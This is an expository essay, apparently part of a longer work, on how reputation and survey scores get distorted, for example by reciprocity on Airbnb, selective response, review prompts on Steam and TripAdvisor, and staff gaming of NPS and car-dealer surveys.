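Airbnb switched to blind reviews in the summer of 2014. Until then, it published each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it. In an experiment that began on 8 May that year, it kept this rule for a control group and, for a treatment group, hid each review until the other side had written one or the time for reviewing had run out. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analysed stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June.

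*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that hiding reviews increased the rate of reviews with negative text by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts. Guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, which fits a decline in retaliation, because they could no longer see a critical review from the host before writing their own. The average rating from guests fell by 0.25%.

These are relative changes, and the absolute changes are small. The share of guests' reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. For hosts, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points and stayed at about 3%. Much of the 17% comes from hosts writing 10% more reviews of every kind, partly because they were curious to see what the guest had said. A fall of 0.25% from an average of about 4.7 is roughly a hundredth of a star.

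The loss of retaliatory one-star ratings raised the average, while additional two-, three- and four-star ratings lowered it, so guests became more candid than the average alone suggests. But 73% of guests who left a rating still gave five stars, down only from 74%, even though the host could no longer retaliate with a bad review.

Airbnb extended the new rule to the whole site in July 2014, and Fradkin and colleagues found that ratings then shifted much as they had in the experiment. This suggests that the experiment's result was not due to guests needing longer than five weeks to notice the rule. Ratings were also compressed among hosts who had never known the old system. In *You Get What You Give*, Proserpio, Xu and Zervas (2018) studied American hosts who joined from July 2014 onwards, and 91.6% of those hosts' rated listings displayed at least 4.5 stars.

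Fradkin and colleagues found that greater candour brought no reduction in adverse selection, which here means poor listings winning bookings because guests cannot tell them from good ones. This is unsurprising, because the average rating moved by only a hundredth of a star and Airbnb rounds it to the nearest half star. Honest ratings could improve the laboratory market much more. Under eBay's old rules, 44% of buyers' feedback there was negative, so retaliation could suppress many more complaints than on a real platform.

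### Pressure without retaliation

Raters who don't fear retaliation may still not want to hurt the person they are rating. On the online labour market described in the previous section, some employers hid their dissatisfaction even though freelancers could not retaliate with a bad rating. This reluctance is more relevant to AI than retaliation is, because an assistant does not publicly rate its users.

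Sympathy is easiest to understand when a low score can lead to someone losing their job. A Chicago Uber driver whose other ratings are all fives falls below the 4.4 cut-off only if more than 15% of rated trips get one star, or more than 60% get four stars. A single four-star rating among 500 lowers the average by only 0.002. Among a driver's first ten ratings, it lowers the average by 0.1, and a one-star rating lowers it by 0.4. One passenger's leniency therefore usually makes almost no difference to an established driver, but if most passengers are lenient out of sympathy, Uber loses much of the information it needs to find bad drivers.

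The threshold gives passengers a reason to be generous, but nobody has measured how many stars it adds to ratings in Chicago. Every driver there faced the same rule, so there was no comparison group of passengers who knew their ratings posed no threat to the driver.

Airbnb hosts face a similar problem, though low ratings don't necessarily remove them from the platform. Superhost status, a badge that helps attract bookings, requires an average of at least 4.8, according to Scale Rentals' *The 5-Star Quest* (2026). To keep that average, a host needs at least four five-star ratings for every four-star one. *Four Stars for Peeling Paint and Broken Doors?* (Pohle, 2023) reports that some guests feel pressure to be positive. Scale Rentals also describes guests who pressure hosts for refunds by threatening one-star reviews.

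### Kind hosts and good locations

Personal contact might raise ratings even when nobody's income is at risk. This is difficult to test with overall ratings, because a friendly host may really make a stay better. In *Sellers' behavior and online rating bias*, Abrardi, Raguseo and Rondi (2025) looked instead at the separate score that Airbnb guests give for location, because a host's kindness doesn't change how far the apartment is from sights such as the Sagrada Família.

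The researchers used 2019 data from Barcelona, focusing on 4,150 entire apartments. They calculated each apartment's average distance from 14 tourist attractions and estimated the host's kindness from sentences about the host in guests' reviews. One measure was how often guests used the host's first name, and the other two used software to judge how warmly guests wrote. On all three measures, kinder hosts had higher location scores at the same distance, and kindness made more difference for apartments farther out. Since about 2014, Airbnb had been hiding reviews until both guest and host had written one, so guests were not responding to a review they had already seen.

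Abrardi and colleagues interpret this as guests repaying kindness with an overly generous score. But the measure of kindness comes from the guests, and a cheerful guest may praise both the host and the neighbourhood whatever the host does. Distance from attractions also leaves out much of what makes a location pleasant, such as a quiet street or a nearby metro station. Abrardi and colleagues used the pandemic shutdown of 2020 to check that kindness led to bookings and not the reverse, but that check does not cover the location scores.

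Proserpio and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which host and guest reciprocate each other's effort and ratings can be entirely honest. In their model, each side chooses how hard to try, and the burden of trying rises with the square of the effort. Each also benefits from a shared experience, which in the simplest symmetrical case is worth √(eᵢ × eₕ), where eᵢ is the guest's effort and eₕ the host's. More effort from one side therefore gives the other more reason to try, as when a guest's tidiness encourages the host to be helpful.

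Suppose a host comes to care twice as much about the shared experience, and neither the host nor the guest is thinking about ratings. The host's effort rises by 68%. The guest's effort rises by 19% in response, although the guest's preferences have not changed. The shared experience becomes worth 41% more, so a truthful guest rates it higher.

In the American data, hosts who wrote longer reviews of their guests had higher ratings, as did hosts who approved each booking themselves. Proserpio and colleagues treat both habits as signs that a host values reciprocity, though they could equally be signs of conscientiousness. They also found that people who let their homes occasionally had higher ratings than those who let them for most of the year. The gap remained after they controlled for two rough indicators of face-to-face contact, whether guests had private accommodation and whether the host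 had several listings, so they concluded that contact was unlikely to explain it. This counts against earlier work by Fradkin and co-authors, which attributed some of the positive bias on Airbnb to guests holding back criticism after meeting a host.

The Barcelona results fit the bias account better than the effort account, since a host's effort should not improve a location. But the two groups of researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. If a host drives guests into town and they rate the location highly, Abrardi and colleagues call the score biased because the apartment is still far away. On the effort account, the lift improved the stay and the guests are right to reward it.

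Neither study assigned contact at random. An experiment could randomly assign guests to meet the host or collect the keys from a lockbox, then compare both overall ratings and location scores. Higher overall ratings among guests who met the host could reflect a better stay, but higher location scores for the same apartments would be hard to explain unless the meeting biased the scores.

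## Who answers, and what asking for ratings does to the score

Many customers never leave a rating, so companies usually ask more of them to do so. This brings in more ratings but also changes who gives them, so the score may rise or fall even if the product stays the same.

### What silence hides

Product ratings in online shops often form a J shape, with many five-star ratings, a smaller group of one-star ratings and few in between. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, found this shape among unprompted reviews at four large retailers. They cite earlier work by Hu, Zhang and Pavlou suggesting that very satisfied and very dissatisfied customers are the most likely to write reviews.

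Suppose 100 buyers rate a kettle in their heads: 10 would give it one star, 10 two, 20 three, 40 four and 20 five. If 40% of those with one-star or five-star opinions write a review, but only 10% of the others do, the shop receives 4 one-star reviews, 1 two-star, 2 three-star, 4 four-star and 8 five-star. The average barely changes, from 3.5 to 3.6, but the share of five-star ratings rises from 20% to 42% and the share of one-star ratings from 10% to 21%. Four stars, the most common opinion among buyers, falls from 40% to 21%.

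The average rating overstates satisfaction when unhappy customers leave ratings less often than happy ones. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to estimate how eBay traders who left no rating felt. They studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held in 2002, when buyers and sellers could still rate each other. Buyers rated 68% of the auctions, and 99% of their ratings were positive.

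In their basic model, each trader's experience is good, mediocre or bad. They assume that a trader either reports it truthfully or stays silent, and that the chance of reporting depends on the experience. If πᵢⱼ is the share of auctions in which the buyer has experience i and the seller has experience j, and bᵢ and sⱼ are their chances of reporting, then both report in a share πᵢⱼbᵢsⱼ of auctions and neither does in a share πᵢⱼ(1 − bᵢ)(1 − sⱼ). Similar equations cover auctions in which only one side reports. Together, the equations link 16 observable patterns of ratings and silence to 15 unknowns, which the researchers estimated by finding the values that best fitted the data. The following table applies their estimates to 1,000 buyers.

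| Buyer's experience | Number of buyers | Chance of leaving a rating | Ratings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 815 | 82.4% | 672 positive |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 174 | 1.7% | 3 neutral |
| Very dissatisfied | 11 | 41.1% | 5 negative |

In the model, about 99% of ratings are positive, as on eBay, although almost a fifth of buyers are dissatisfied. A more detailed version uses the timing of ratings and allows one trader's rating to influence the other's. In that version, about 21% of buyers are dissatisfied, the figure mentioned in the previous section, and nearly all of them only mildly.

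The basic model infers much of the dissatisfaction from auctions that neither side rated. If all traders had been satisfied and had rated independently at the estimated rates, both would have stayed silent in about 2% of auctions. Both stayed silent in 11.8%, and the model attributes most of the excess to pairs of mildly dissatisfied traders. But both traders might also stay silent because the sale was too small to bother rating, and half of these auctions closed at $15.50 or less.

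Unhappy customers can stay quiet even when they have no seller to fear. *De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* estimates that customers of Blockbuster's website posted a review of a film 32% of the time when they were satisfied, 23% when they were indifferent and 6% when they were unsatisfied. If 60 of 100 customers were satisfied, 20 indifferent and 20 unsatisfied, these rates would produce about 25 reviews, only one of them from an unsatisfied customer. This doesn't fit the usual explanation of the J shape, since indifferent customers posted almost four times as often as unsatisfied ones.

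### What a response rate can and cannot tell

Bain & Company illustrates the problem with an imaginary firm that surveys its customers and hears from 20% of them. Of those who answer, 60% are promoters and 10% are detractors, so the firm reports an NPS of 50. It then studies the buying habits of the customers who didn't answer and concludes that 10% are promoters, 40% are passives and 50% are detractors. Their NPS is −40. The score for all customers is therefore

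0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−40) = −22.

Without the study of buying habits, the firm could say very little about its customers as a whole. The NPS of the customers who didn't answer could be anything from −100 to 100, so the overall score could lie anywhere between −70 and 90. If 80% had answered and their score had still been 50, the range would be 20 to 60. A high response rate limits how wrong the score can be, but only if the firm surveyed a fair sample and staff did not choose who received the questions.

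Bain treats a consumer response rate below 40% as a warning. If a firm can't study the customers who didn't respond, Bain suggests counting them all as detractors, or half as detractors and half as passives. For the imaginary firm, these rules would give scores of −70 and −30. Both rules of thumb assume that customers who don't respond are usually dissatisfied.

How a firm asks for ratings can affect the score as much as how many people reply. Bain describes a restaurant chain that was considering buying a rival. A market researcher questioned customers as they left the rival's restaurants and found an NPS of almost 40. An email survey of a broader sample gave −39. The two surveys reached different people, but customers may also have been more polite in person, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from selection.

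### Emails to shoppers and hotel guests

At the retailers that Askalidis and Malthouse studied, the silent customers seem to have been happier than those who wrote reviews unprompted. The researchers had 238,809 reviews of 27,574 products and knew which reviewers had followed a link in an email from the retailer and which had come to the website on their own. Those who followed the link gave an average of 4.3 stars, compared with 3.88 for the others, and left far fewer one- and two-star ratings. Askalidis and Malthouse conclude that dissatisfied customers are more likely to write without a prompt, and that emails bring in contented customers who would otherwise have said nothing. A retailer that followed Bain's advice and treated its silent customers as detractors could therefore have badly misjudged them.

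The emails also changed how ratings developed over a product's life. Each successive unprompted review was about 0.0125 stars lower on average, so the twentieth was roughly a quarter of a star below the first. Ratings from emailed customers stayed level. People who reviewed on the website could see the existing ratings as they wrote, but the page linked from the email hid them, so visible ratings may have influenced who wrote and what they said. But the groups also differed in other ways. All the emailed reviewers were verified buyers, and almost none of the website reviewers were.

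Hotels saw a similar increase in ratings. In 2012 TripAdvisor began offering them a tool for emailing guests to ask for a review. *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares TripAdvisor reviews with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had no such tool at the time. If a hotel had simply improved, its ratings should have risen on both sites. Wang (2026) summarizes the results, which come from more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels. After a hotel started using the tool, it received 34.3% more reviews a month, and its average rating rose by 0.151 stars. Smaller, cheaper and lower-rated hotels gained most.

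The number of unsolicited reviews fell by 15.5%. A hotel that previously received 100 reviews a month, all unsolicited, would now receive about 134, 50 of them solicited. If the unsolicited ratings stayed the same, the solicited ratings would have to be about 0.4 stars higher than them to raise the average by 0.151 stars. That is close to the gap between the ratings of emailed and unprompted reviewers at the retailers.

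Solicited reviews were also less specific and 16.9% shorter. Guests who wrote unprompted described the breakfast, the parking and the speed of the internet, while those who responded to an email more often praised the staff's courtesy or the hotel's quality in general terms. At the retailers, reviews requested by email were about half as long as the others, though readers who voted on them found both kinds equally helpful.

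The two studies reached different conclusions about whether requesting reviews discourages people from writing them unprompted. Askalidis and Malthouse found no change in the number or character of unprompted reviews after retailers began sending emails. Wang attributes the fall on TripAdvisor to lost motivation, arguing that people who enjoy helping other travellers feel less inclined to write once a hotel starts requesting reviews. She rejects the explanation that the same guests switched to the email link, because people whose first review had been unsolicited wrote fewer reviews in total. Disclosure might explain the difference. According to Wang's university (HKUST, 2025), TripAdvisor labels solicited reviews, whereas shoppers at the four retailers could not tell which reviews had come from an email.

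### Paying for reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb tested a stronger incentive between April 2014 and May 2016. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses the experiment, which covered about 655,000 listings that had received a booking but no reviews. Eight or nine days after guests left, Airbnb sent a reminder to those who had not written a review. For a randomly chosen half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon in return for a review.

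The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37.1% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If the coupon did not affect guests who would have written anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, and 49% of them were five-star reviews, compared with 63% in the control group. The coupon drew reviews from guests on shorter and cheaper trips. These guests had given five stars on earlier trips about as often as those who reviewed without a coupon, so they were not harsher raters in general.

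These results suggest that the coupon corrected some of the selection bias. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about employer reviews on Glassdoor in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (2018). People with moderate opinions were less motivated to write those reviews than people with extreme ones. But even with the coupon, 63% of the Airbnb guests didn't write a review, and these guests were more likely to have complained to Airbnb about their stay.

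The additional reviews did not help later guests choose better. Listings in the coupon group received slightly more bookings, but the bookings were shorter, so the number of nights sold did not measurably change. People who later stayed at those listings booked 1.6% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year than people who stayed at the control listings. The difference was about 1% after Fradkin and Holtz adjusted for guest and trip characteristics.

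The researchers suggest that five-star reviews made some mediocre listings look better than they were. A five-star rating was weaker evidence of quality in the coupon group, where the next guest's rating was 0.02 stars lower than it was after a five-star rating in the control group. The difference is tiny, and the researchers advise caution because it compares only listings that received a review. The coupon also had little time to matter, because the typical listing in the control group received its first review only six days later than its counterpart in the coupon group.

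In this experiment, each five-star rating became slightly less informative, even though scores fell and the number of ratings rose. Those changes would normally suggest more candid ratings, so the average alone would have been misleading.

### A prompt after three hours of play

On Steam, Valve's online store for computer games, players either recommend a game or don't, and the game's score is the percentage of positive reviews. On 30 October 2019, Valve began asking players for reviews inside the Steam software, and the store's daily total rose from about 17,000 reviews to about 70,000.

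*Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines the change using 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games. Each review records how long its author had played. Valve doesn't publish when the prompt appears, but it is fairly obvious from the data that it appears at three hours of play. Before the launch, players wrote 3,255 reviews at 179 minutes and 3,390 at 180 minutes. After it, they wrote 2,316 and 11,163, and there were 4.25 times as many reviews in the half hour above the three-hour threshold as in the half hour below it.

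Before the launch, the share of positive reviews was 0.8 percentage points higher just above the threshold than just below it. Afterwards the gap was 7.4 points, so the prompt raised the positive share by about 6.6 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that 96.4% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 85.9% of those just below the threshold. One plausible reason is that players who dislike a game quit before three hours and never see the prompt. The researchers couldn't observe players quitting, so they didn't test this directly.

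In games with enough reviews in both periods, positive reviews per game rose from 23.4 to 65.7 a day, while negative reviews rose from 5.2 to 6.4. The score went up mostly because the prompt brought in more positive reviews.

At first, the scores remained about as useful for choosing between games. Chen and colleagues sampled 50 player reviews per game and compared the resulting ranking with the one from Metacritic, a site that collects professional reviews. The correlation was 0.42 before the prompt's launch and 0.41 in the following year or so. With 200 reviews per game, it fell from 0.42 to 0.39, and then to 0.35 in 2021–22. The later decline may not be due to the prompt, since games change after release while critics' scores mostly don't.

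The prompt had a much larger effect on how the score responded when players' opinions of a game changed. Chen and colleagues tracked those opinions through reviews that players wrote in their first two hours, before the prompt could reach them. Before the prompt was launched, if the positive share of these early reviews fell by 10 points in a month, the share among players at three to four hours fell by 7.3 points. After the launch, it fell by only 1.8 points. Among players at two to three hours, who had not yet reached the prompt, the fall shrank much less, from 8.1 points to 6.4.

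Steam also labels each score, for example as "Mixed" or "Very Positive", and the label changes at 95%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20%. Chen and colleagues applied these boundaries separately to reviews from just above and just below the threshold. They counted a month as a downturn if the early reviews fell at least 10 points below their recent median. Just above the threshold, the label dropped in 42% of downturns before the launch and 12% after it. Just below the threshold, it dropped in 47% before and 41% after. But there were only 32 downturns after the launch, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two changes runs from −50 to +3 percentage points.

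### The arithmetic of the ceiling

Part of this loss of movement is purely mathematical. Let R be the share of positive reviews. The log-odds of a positive review are x = ln(R / (1 − R)), the natural logarithm of the number of positive reviews for every negative one. A fall of 0.5 in x always means that this number has dropped by 39%, whether the game was popular or not. The effect on the score depends on where it started, because a small change dx in the log-odds changes the score by

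dR = R(1 − R)dx.

The factor R(1 − R) is 0.21 at a score of 70% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same small change in opinion moves the lower score 4.4 times as far.

For a larger change, working with the odds directly is more accurate. A game with a score of 70% has 2.33 positive reviews for every negative one. If the log-odds fall by 0.5, that ratio drops to 1.42 and the score to 58.6%. A game with a score of 95% has a ratio of 19. The same fall in log-odds reduces it to 11.5, but the score drops only to 92%.

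Fixed labels make the difference more visible. The same fall takes a score of 75% to 64.5%, which changes its label because it crosses the boundary at 70%. A score of 94% falls to 90.5% and keeps its label, because the next boundary down is at 80%. The share of negative reviews would have been a clearer warning. At a score of 95%, a fall of 0.5 raises negative reviews from 5 in every 100 to 8.

A small movement is also harder to distinguish from chance. If a score comes from n reviews, random variation typically moves its log-odds by about 1 / √(nR(1 − R)), which is the standard error. Suppose we want a fall of 0.5 to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for treating a change as real, and we know the earlier score exactly. We then need

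n = 16 / (R(1 − R)).

| Starting score | Score after a fall of 0.5 in log-odds | Reviews needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58.6% | 76 |
| 95% | 92.0% | 337 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 1,616 |

The ceiling accounts for only about half of the loss on Steam. The players who reviewed because of the prompt also reacted less to whatever was changing early players' opinions. In each game's worst months, 81.4% of reviews just below the threshold were positive, compared with 88.1% in other months. Among the added reviews, 96.1% were positive in the worst months and 97.0% in other months. Measured in log-odds, so that the ceiling doesn't matter, the positive share fell about half as far among the added reviews as it did just below the threshold.

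This further raises the number of reviews needed. If the log-odds respond only a fraction φ as strongly as before, a platform needs 1/φ² times as many reviews to detect the same event. Chen and colleagues estimate φ at about 0.70 just above the threshold, with wide uncertainty. That doubles the number needed, and the higher scores there nearly double it again, to about 3.9 times as many. The typical number of reviews per game each month rose from 47 to 176, a factor of 3.7. By this calculation, the prompt brought in almost enough extra reviews to make up for each one being less informative.

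### Sensitivity and criterion

Chen and colleagues describe these effects using signal detection theory, which applies to any system that has to decide from noisy evidence whether something has happened. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates real changes from ordinary variation. The criterion is how strong the evidence has to be before the system reacts. A smoke alarm can miss a fire because its trigger is set too high, which is a problem of criterion, or because its sensor is poor, which is a problem of sensitivity that resetting the trigger cannot fix.

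To measure both, let H be the share of downturns in which the label drops and F the share of calm months in which it drops. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller percentages become negative. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The researchers also reconstructed the 30-day score that shoppers would have seen. Its label dropped in 38% of downturns and 10% of calm months before the launch, and in 9% and 3% afterwards. The criterion rose from 0.79 to 1.59, so the label had become much less likely to react to anything, including noise. Sensitivity also fell, from 0.96 to 0.58, but the prompt may not have caused this, because the early reviews that define a downturn had become less reliable and this public score has no comparison group.

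Comparing reviews on either side of the three-hour threshold avoids this problem, because the early reviews changed in the same way for both groups.

| | Just below the threshold, before → after | Just above the threshold, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of downturns in which the label drops | 47% → 41% | 42% → 12% |
| Share of calm months in which the label drops | 18% → 11% | 14% → 8% |
| Correlation with early reviews, using 20 reviews a month | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
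| Correlation with early reviews, using all reviews | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.22 |

When the comparison used 20 reviews from each group, the correlation with early reviews fell by 0.09 more above the threshold than below it. When it used all the reviews, the difference was only 0.03 and could easily have been chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that each review carried less information about change, but the larger number of reviews made up for most of the loss. A larger loss is still possible, since the confidence interval includes a fall of 0.13, about a third of the original correlation.

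If the scores still contain the information, a better rule should be able to recover it. Just above the threshold, a rule that the researchers adjusted to the new, higher scores caught 12 percentage points more of the downturns than the fixed label did, at the same false-alarm rate. On the reconstructed public score, however, no rule they tried beat the label at the label's low false-alarm rate. A platform could still catch more downturns by accepting more false alarms. A rule that reacted to falls in the score caught 27% of downturns when allowed false alarms in 10% of calm months, and 39% when allowed them in 20%. Before the launch, the same kind of rule caught 38% and 56% at those rates.

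A downturn in the early reviews doesn't necessarily mean the game has a fault. Chen and colleagues also collected 143 cases in which developers publicly acknowledged a failure, such as an outage or lost progress. These failures hardly affected the early reviews. But compared with quiet periods in the same games, the score across all reviews fell by 1.0 points before the launch and 2.9 points after it. The prompt had added far more praise than complaints, and failures mainly produced complaints, so they could still move the score. Only 25 of the failures after the launch had enough reviews to use, but they give no sign that the prompt hid serious faults.

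The study covers popular games on a single platform, and most of the period after the launch falls in the pandemic. But the effect is absent at other playing times and before the launch, as expected if the prompts caused it. Chen and colleagues expect prompts to have similar effects on app stores, delivery services and the feedback buttons of AI assistants, but they have no evidence from any of these.

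### When compression destroys information

Compressed scores can be converted back to the originals if the compression changes every score in a predictable way. Suppose a prompt multiplies each game's odds of a positive review by 2.3, roughly the average effect on Steam. A game at 70% rises to 84% and a game at 90% rises to 95%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 11, but the order stays the same, and anyone who knows the prompt's effect can work out the original scores. The actual effect varied between games, and lower-scoring games gained more, so some games changed places.

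Compression destroys information when people with different experiences give the same answer. Enough ratings will distinguish good drivers from mediocre ones if the mediocre ones get even slightly fewer five-star ratings, but not if every passenger gives both kinds of driver five stars. Hui and colleagues calculated from a model fitted to eBay data that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings are biased. Identifying a seller's type is easier than noticing within a month that a good seller has become worse.

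Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, points out that collecting more reviews reduces random error but can make selection bias worse. If unhappy customers never reach the prompt, even a million prompted ratings will precisely measure only how the other customers feel. Many sellers also cannot collect enough ratings for a precise score. A popular game may get hundreds of reviews in a month, but a holiday flat with a 95% score and 30 guests a year would need more than a decade to collect 337 ratings, even if every guest left one.

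## How staff and managers push survey scores up

An email or a prompt can unintentionally distort a survey's result by changing who answers. Employees whose pay depends on the score have a reason to distort it on purpose, and managers with the same incentive often design the survey. American car dealerships are the best-known case, but retailers, insurers and telecom companies have had similar problems.

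Executives at large companies share this incentive. Low (2019), in *Why CEOs Are Embracing 'Net Promoter Score' As A Performance Metric*, reposted an investigation by Khadeeja Safdar and Inti Pacheco of the Wall Street Journal. They found that 50 companies in the S&P 500 share index cited the NPS more than 150 times on earnings calls in 2018, over four times as often as five years earlier. Companies including American Express, Best Buy and Citigroup used the score in setting executives' pay. In all the mentions they tracked, no executive said that the score had fallen. This doesn't prove that anyone falsified a score, because executives can avoid the subject in a bad year. Some companies do admit to declines. According to Dawes (2023), in *The Net Promoter Score*, the British bank NatWest disclosed in its 2020 annual report that its scores had been falling for several years.

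### What one more point is worth

The NPS gives employees a reason to concentrate on particular customers because it changes only when an answer crosses one of its two cut-offs, between 6 and 7 or between 8 and 9. The table shows how the NPS changes when one customer out of 100 gives a higher answer.

| Change in one customer's answer | Average | NPS | Top-box score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
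| 6 to 7 | +0.01 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 to 8 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 9 | +0.01 | +1 | 0 |
| 9 to 10 | +0.01 | 0 | +1 |

An employee can raise the Net Promoter Score (NPS) and earn a bonus by telling contented customers that only a 9 or 10 counts. A colleague who spends the day calming furious customers may leave the score unchanged.

Managers can also push scores up through the survey's design. Colvin (2020), in *The simple metric that's taking over big business*, describes surveys that colour 9 and 10 green, 7 and 8 yellow and everything else red. Some managers send a separate email explaining which answers count. Others first ask a question that invites praise, because people like to be consistent and then tend to give a high score. A prize draw can also raise scores, since customers may doubt that someone who gives a low score could win.

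Explaining the scale isn't always deceptive. A customer may intend an 8 as a compliment and not know that the company ignores it. Even a satisfied customer may give a low score. Dawes gives the example of someone who is happy with a new vacuum cleaner but doesn't expect to recommend it, because vacuum cleaners seldom come up in conversation. The NPS counts this person as a detractor. But if staff explain the scale to some customers and not to others, the company can no longer compare their scores.

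### Why a nine can be a failure at a car dealership

Local franchise laws protect American car dealers, so manufacturers have limited control over how dealers treat customers. According to a comment in MediaPost's *Car Service Surveys Gaming The System?* (2008), manufacturers exert control through the customer satisfaction index (CSI), a score based on surveys of buyers. Dealers with high scores get larger rebates and a better allocation of cars. Chu and Desai (1995) analysed both this approach and the alternative of helping dealers directly by making good service cheaper to provide.

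Matt Jones, in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores*, draws on 12 years of working at dealerships. Targets of 95% or higher were common, and a salesperson who missed the monthly target usually lost a bonus that could exceed a third of their earnings. After repeated misses, they could lose their job. In his example, a salesperson with six scores of 95% and one of 90% averages 94.3%, so she misses the target even though every customer was happy. One new salesman sold a car to his mother, a schoolteacher, who gave him 90% because she believed everyone can improve.

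Jones writes that an 8 or a 9 is essentially the same as a zero. This is exactly true of top-box scoring, where every answer below the maximum fails, but a 9 does much less damage to an average. To reach a target average of 95%, a salesperson needs (95 − s) / 5 perfect surveys to offset one survey of s%, so a 90% takes one and a zero takes 19. A former sales manager told Jones that it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for a bad one, which by this formula would mean a score of 20%. Even a 90% can cost salespeople the bonus, though, because most receive only a few surveys a month.

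Some car manufacturers use top-box scoring, which counts only the highest rating. In WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys*, Tyler Corder, chief executive of a group of 25 dealerships, complains that his dealers get no credit unless a buyer ticks "completely satisfied", and that "very satisfied" is treated as a bad score.

Salespeople therefore explain the system to buyers. In Harvard Business Review's *Dangers of Linking Pay to Customer Feedback*, Rob Markey, a partner at Bain, recalls buying a luxury car. He was delighted with the purchase until the salesman showed him the survey he would receive and circled two questions. The salesman said that if even one customer gave less than a 10 on either, he could lose his top-seller status, his access to the best cars and his chance of a bonus.

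Maurice FitzGerald, who used the NPS while running customer experience for a software business at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, told Colvin that such begging is "the rule rather than the exception" in American car retailing. FitzGerald was giving his impression rather than citing a count. Some buyers exploit the practice, according to Colvin, by offering a 10 in exchange for another $500 off the price. Dealers also offer buyers inducements for high marks.

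Fear of a low score can also affect how dealers do business. The former sales manager sometimes turned down a sale because he expected the buyer to leave a terrible survey. Another dealer had many elderly customers who liked to spend the whole morning choosing a car, and his staff sometimes took them out to lunch. When the survey asked how long the purchase had taken, these customers gave the number of hours, and the manufacturer complained to the dealership.

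### Unhappy customers who never get the survey

Keeping a dissatisfied customer out of the survey can be easier than changing their mind. Corder describes dealers who enter the wrong address for an unhappy buyer so that the manufacturer's survey never arrives, though he says his own group doesn't do this. Some employees at the electronics retailer Best Buy said they reminded only their happiest customers to respond. Markey watched a shop assistant circle the survey invitation on some customers' receipts and tell them she would get an award if they mentioned her by name.

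Some employees answer the survey themselves. Markey told Colvin about a telecom company that texted customers a survey at the end of each shop visit. Employees replaced the customer's phone number with their own, gave themselves a 10 and then changed the number back.

Managers can exclude far more people by changing the rules for who gets surveyed. Bain & Company describes a call-centre manager who surveyed only customers whose cases had ended in their favour, so those with denied claims never received a survey. Customers who had to call several times about a claim received one only after the last call. Suppose a company pays 80 claims and denies 20. If half of the customers with paid claims are promoters and 10% are detractors, and everyone with a denied claim is a detractor, the NPS for all customers is 12. The manager's rule raises it to 40.

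A survey can also leave out customers because of an honest mistake. Colvin describes a car insurer that surveyed only customers with paid claims because payment seemed to mark the end of the process. The trade magazine Quirk's reports that companies in business-to-business markets let their sales force look through the survey list for "sensitive cases", or leave out customers affected by a product recall. These exclusions may begin as courtesy, but they bias the score just as much as deliberate gaming does.

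Enterprise, a car-rental company, is the usual example of a firm that keeps gaming under control. It bases promotion partly on a branch's top-box score and treats manipulation, which it calls "speeding", as grounds for dismissal. Car manufacturers have less power to do this because dealerships are independent businesses. According to an article in Quirk's, manipulation is not rampant at Enterprise because management has made clear that it won't tolerate it. But Markey reports rumours that some branches altered a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers. Bain says that more than 95% of Enterprise customers who answer the phone complete the survey, but this figure can't be used to detect altered numbers because it excludes customers the interviewers never reach.

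Managers can also raise the score by choosing a favourable survey method. The restaurant chain in the previous section scored almost 40 in person and −39 by email, which suggests how much the method may matter. Fred Reichheld, who invented the NPS, told Colvin that a company can add 30 to 40 points by sending the survey under its own name instead of hiring an outside firm. In the rankings that Colvin published, only 13 points separated the highest-scoring department store from the lowest. If Reichheld's estimate holds for department stores, a store could move from last place to first just by sending the survey under its own name.

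### Does pleading work?

Asking customers for a good score can lower the score they give. *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Jones, Taylor and Reynolds, 2014) reports a study in which participants imagined dealing with a salesperson. Those who imagined the salesperson asking for a positive evaluation rated their satisfaction at 6.82 on a 9-point scale, compared with 7.23 for those who imagined no request (according to Dawn, 2014). The researchers explain this with reactance theory, which holds that people resist when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose. The request also made participants less inclined to buy again or recommend the business, but only if they had a more internal locus of control, meaning that they see their lives as depending mainly on their own actions.

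The participants only imagined the salesperson, so they didn't have to disappoint anyone. A real buyer may like the salesperson or, as the comment in MediaPost points out, depend on the same dealer for repairs, so real requests might raise scores more than imagined ones.

Pleading can also benefit the employee even if it lowers average satisfaction. Suppose that without a request, 40 of 100 customers give a 10, 40 give a 9 and 20 give an 8. After a request, 60 give a 10, 15 give a 9 and 25 are irritated and give a 5. The average drops from 9.2 to 8.6 and the NPS from 80 to 50, but the top-box score rises from 40% to 60%. A salesperson whose bonus depends on the top-box score therefore has an incentive to keep asking. Staff can also choose whom to ask, and customers who are already delighted are less likely to take offence.

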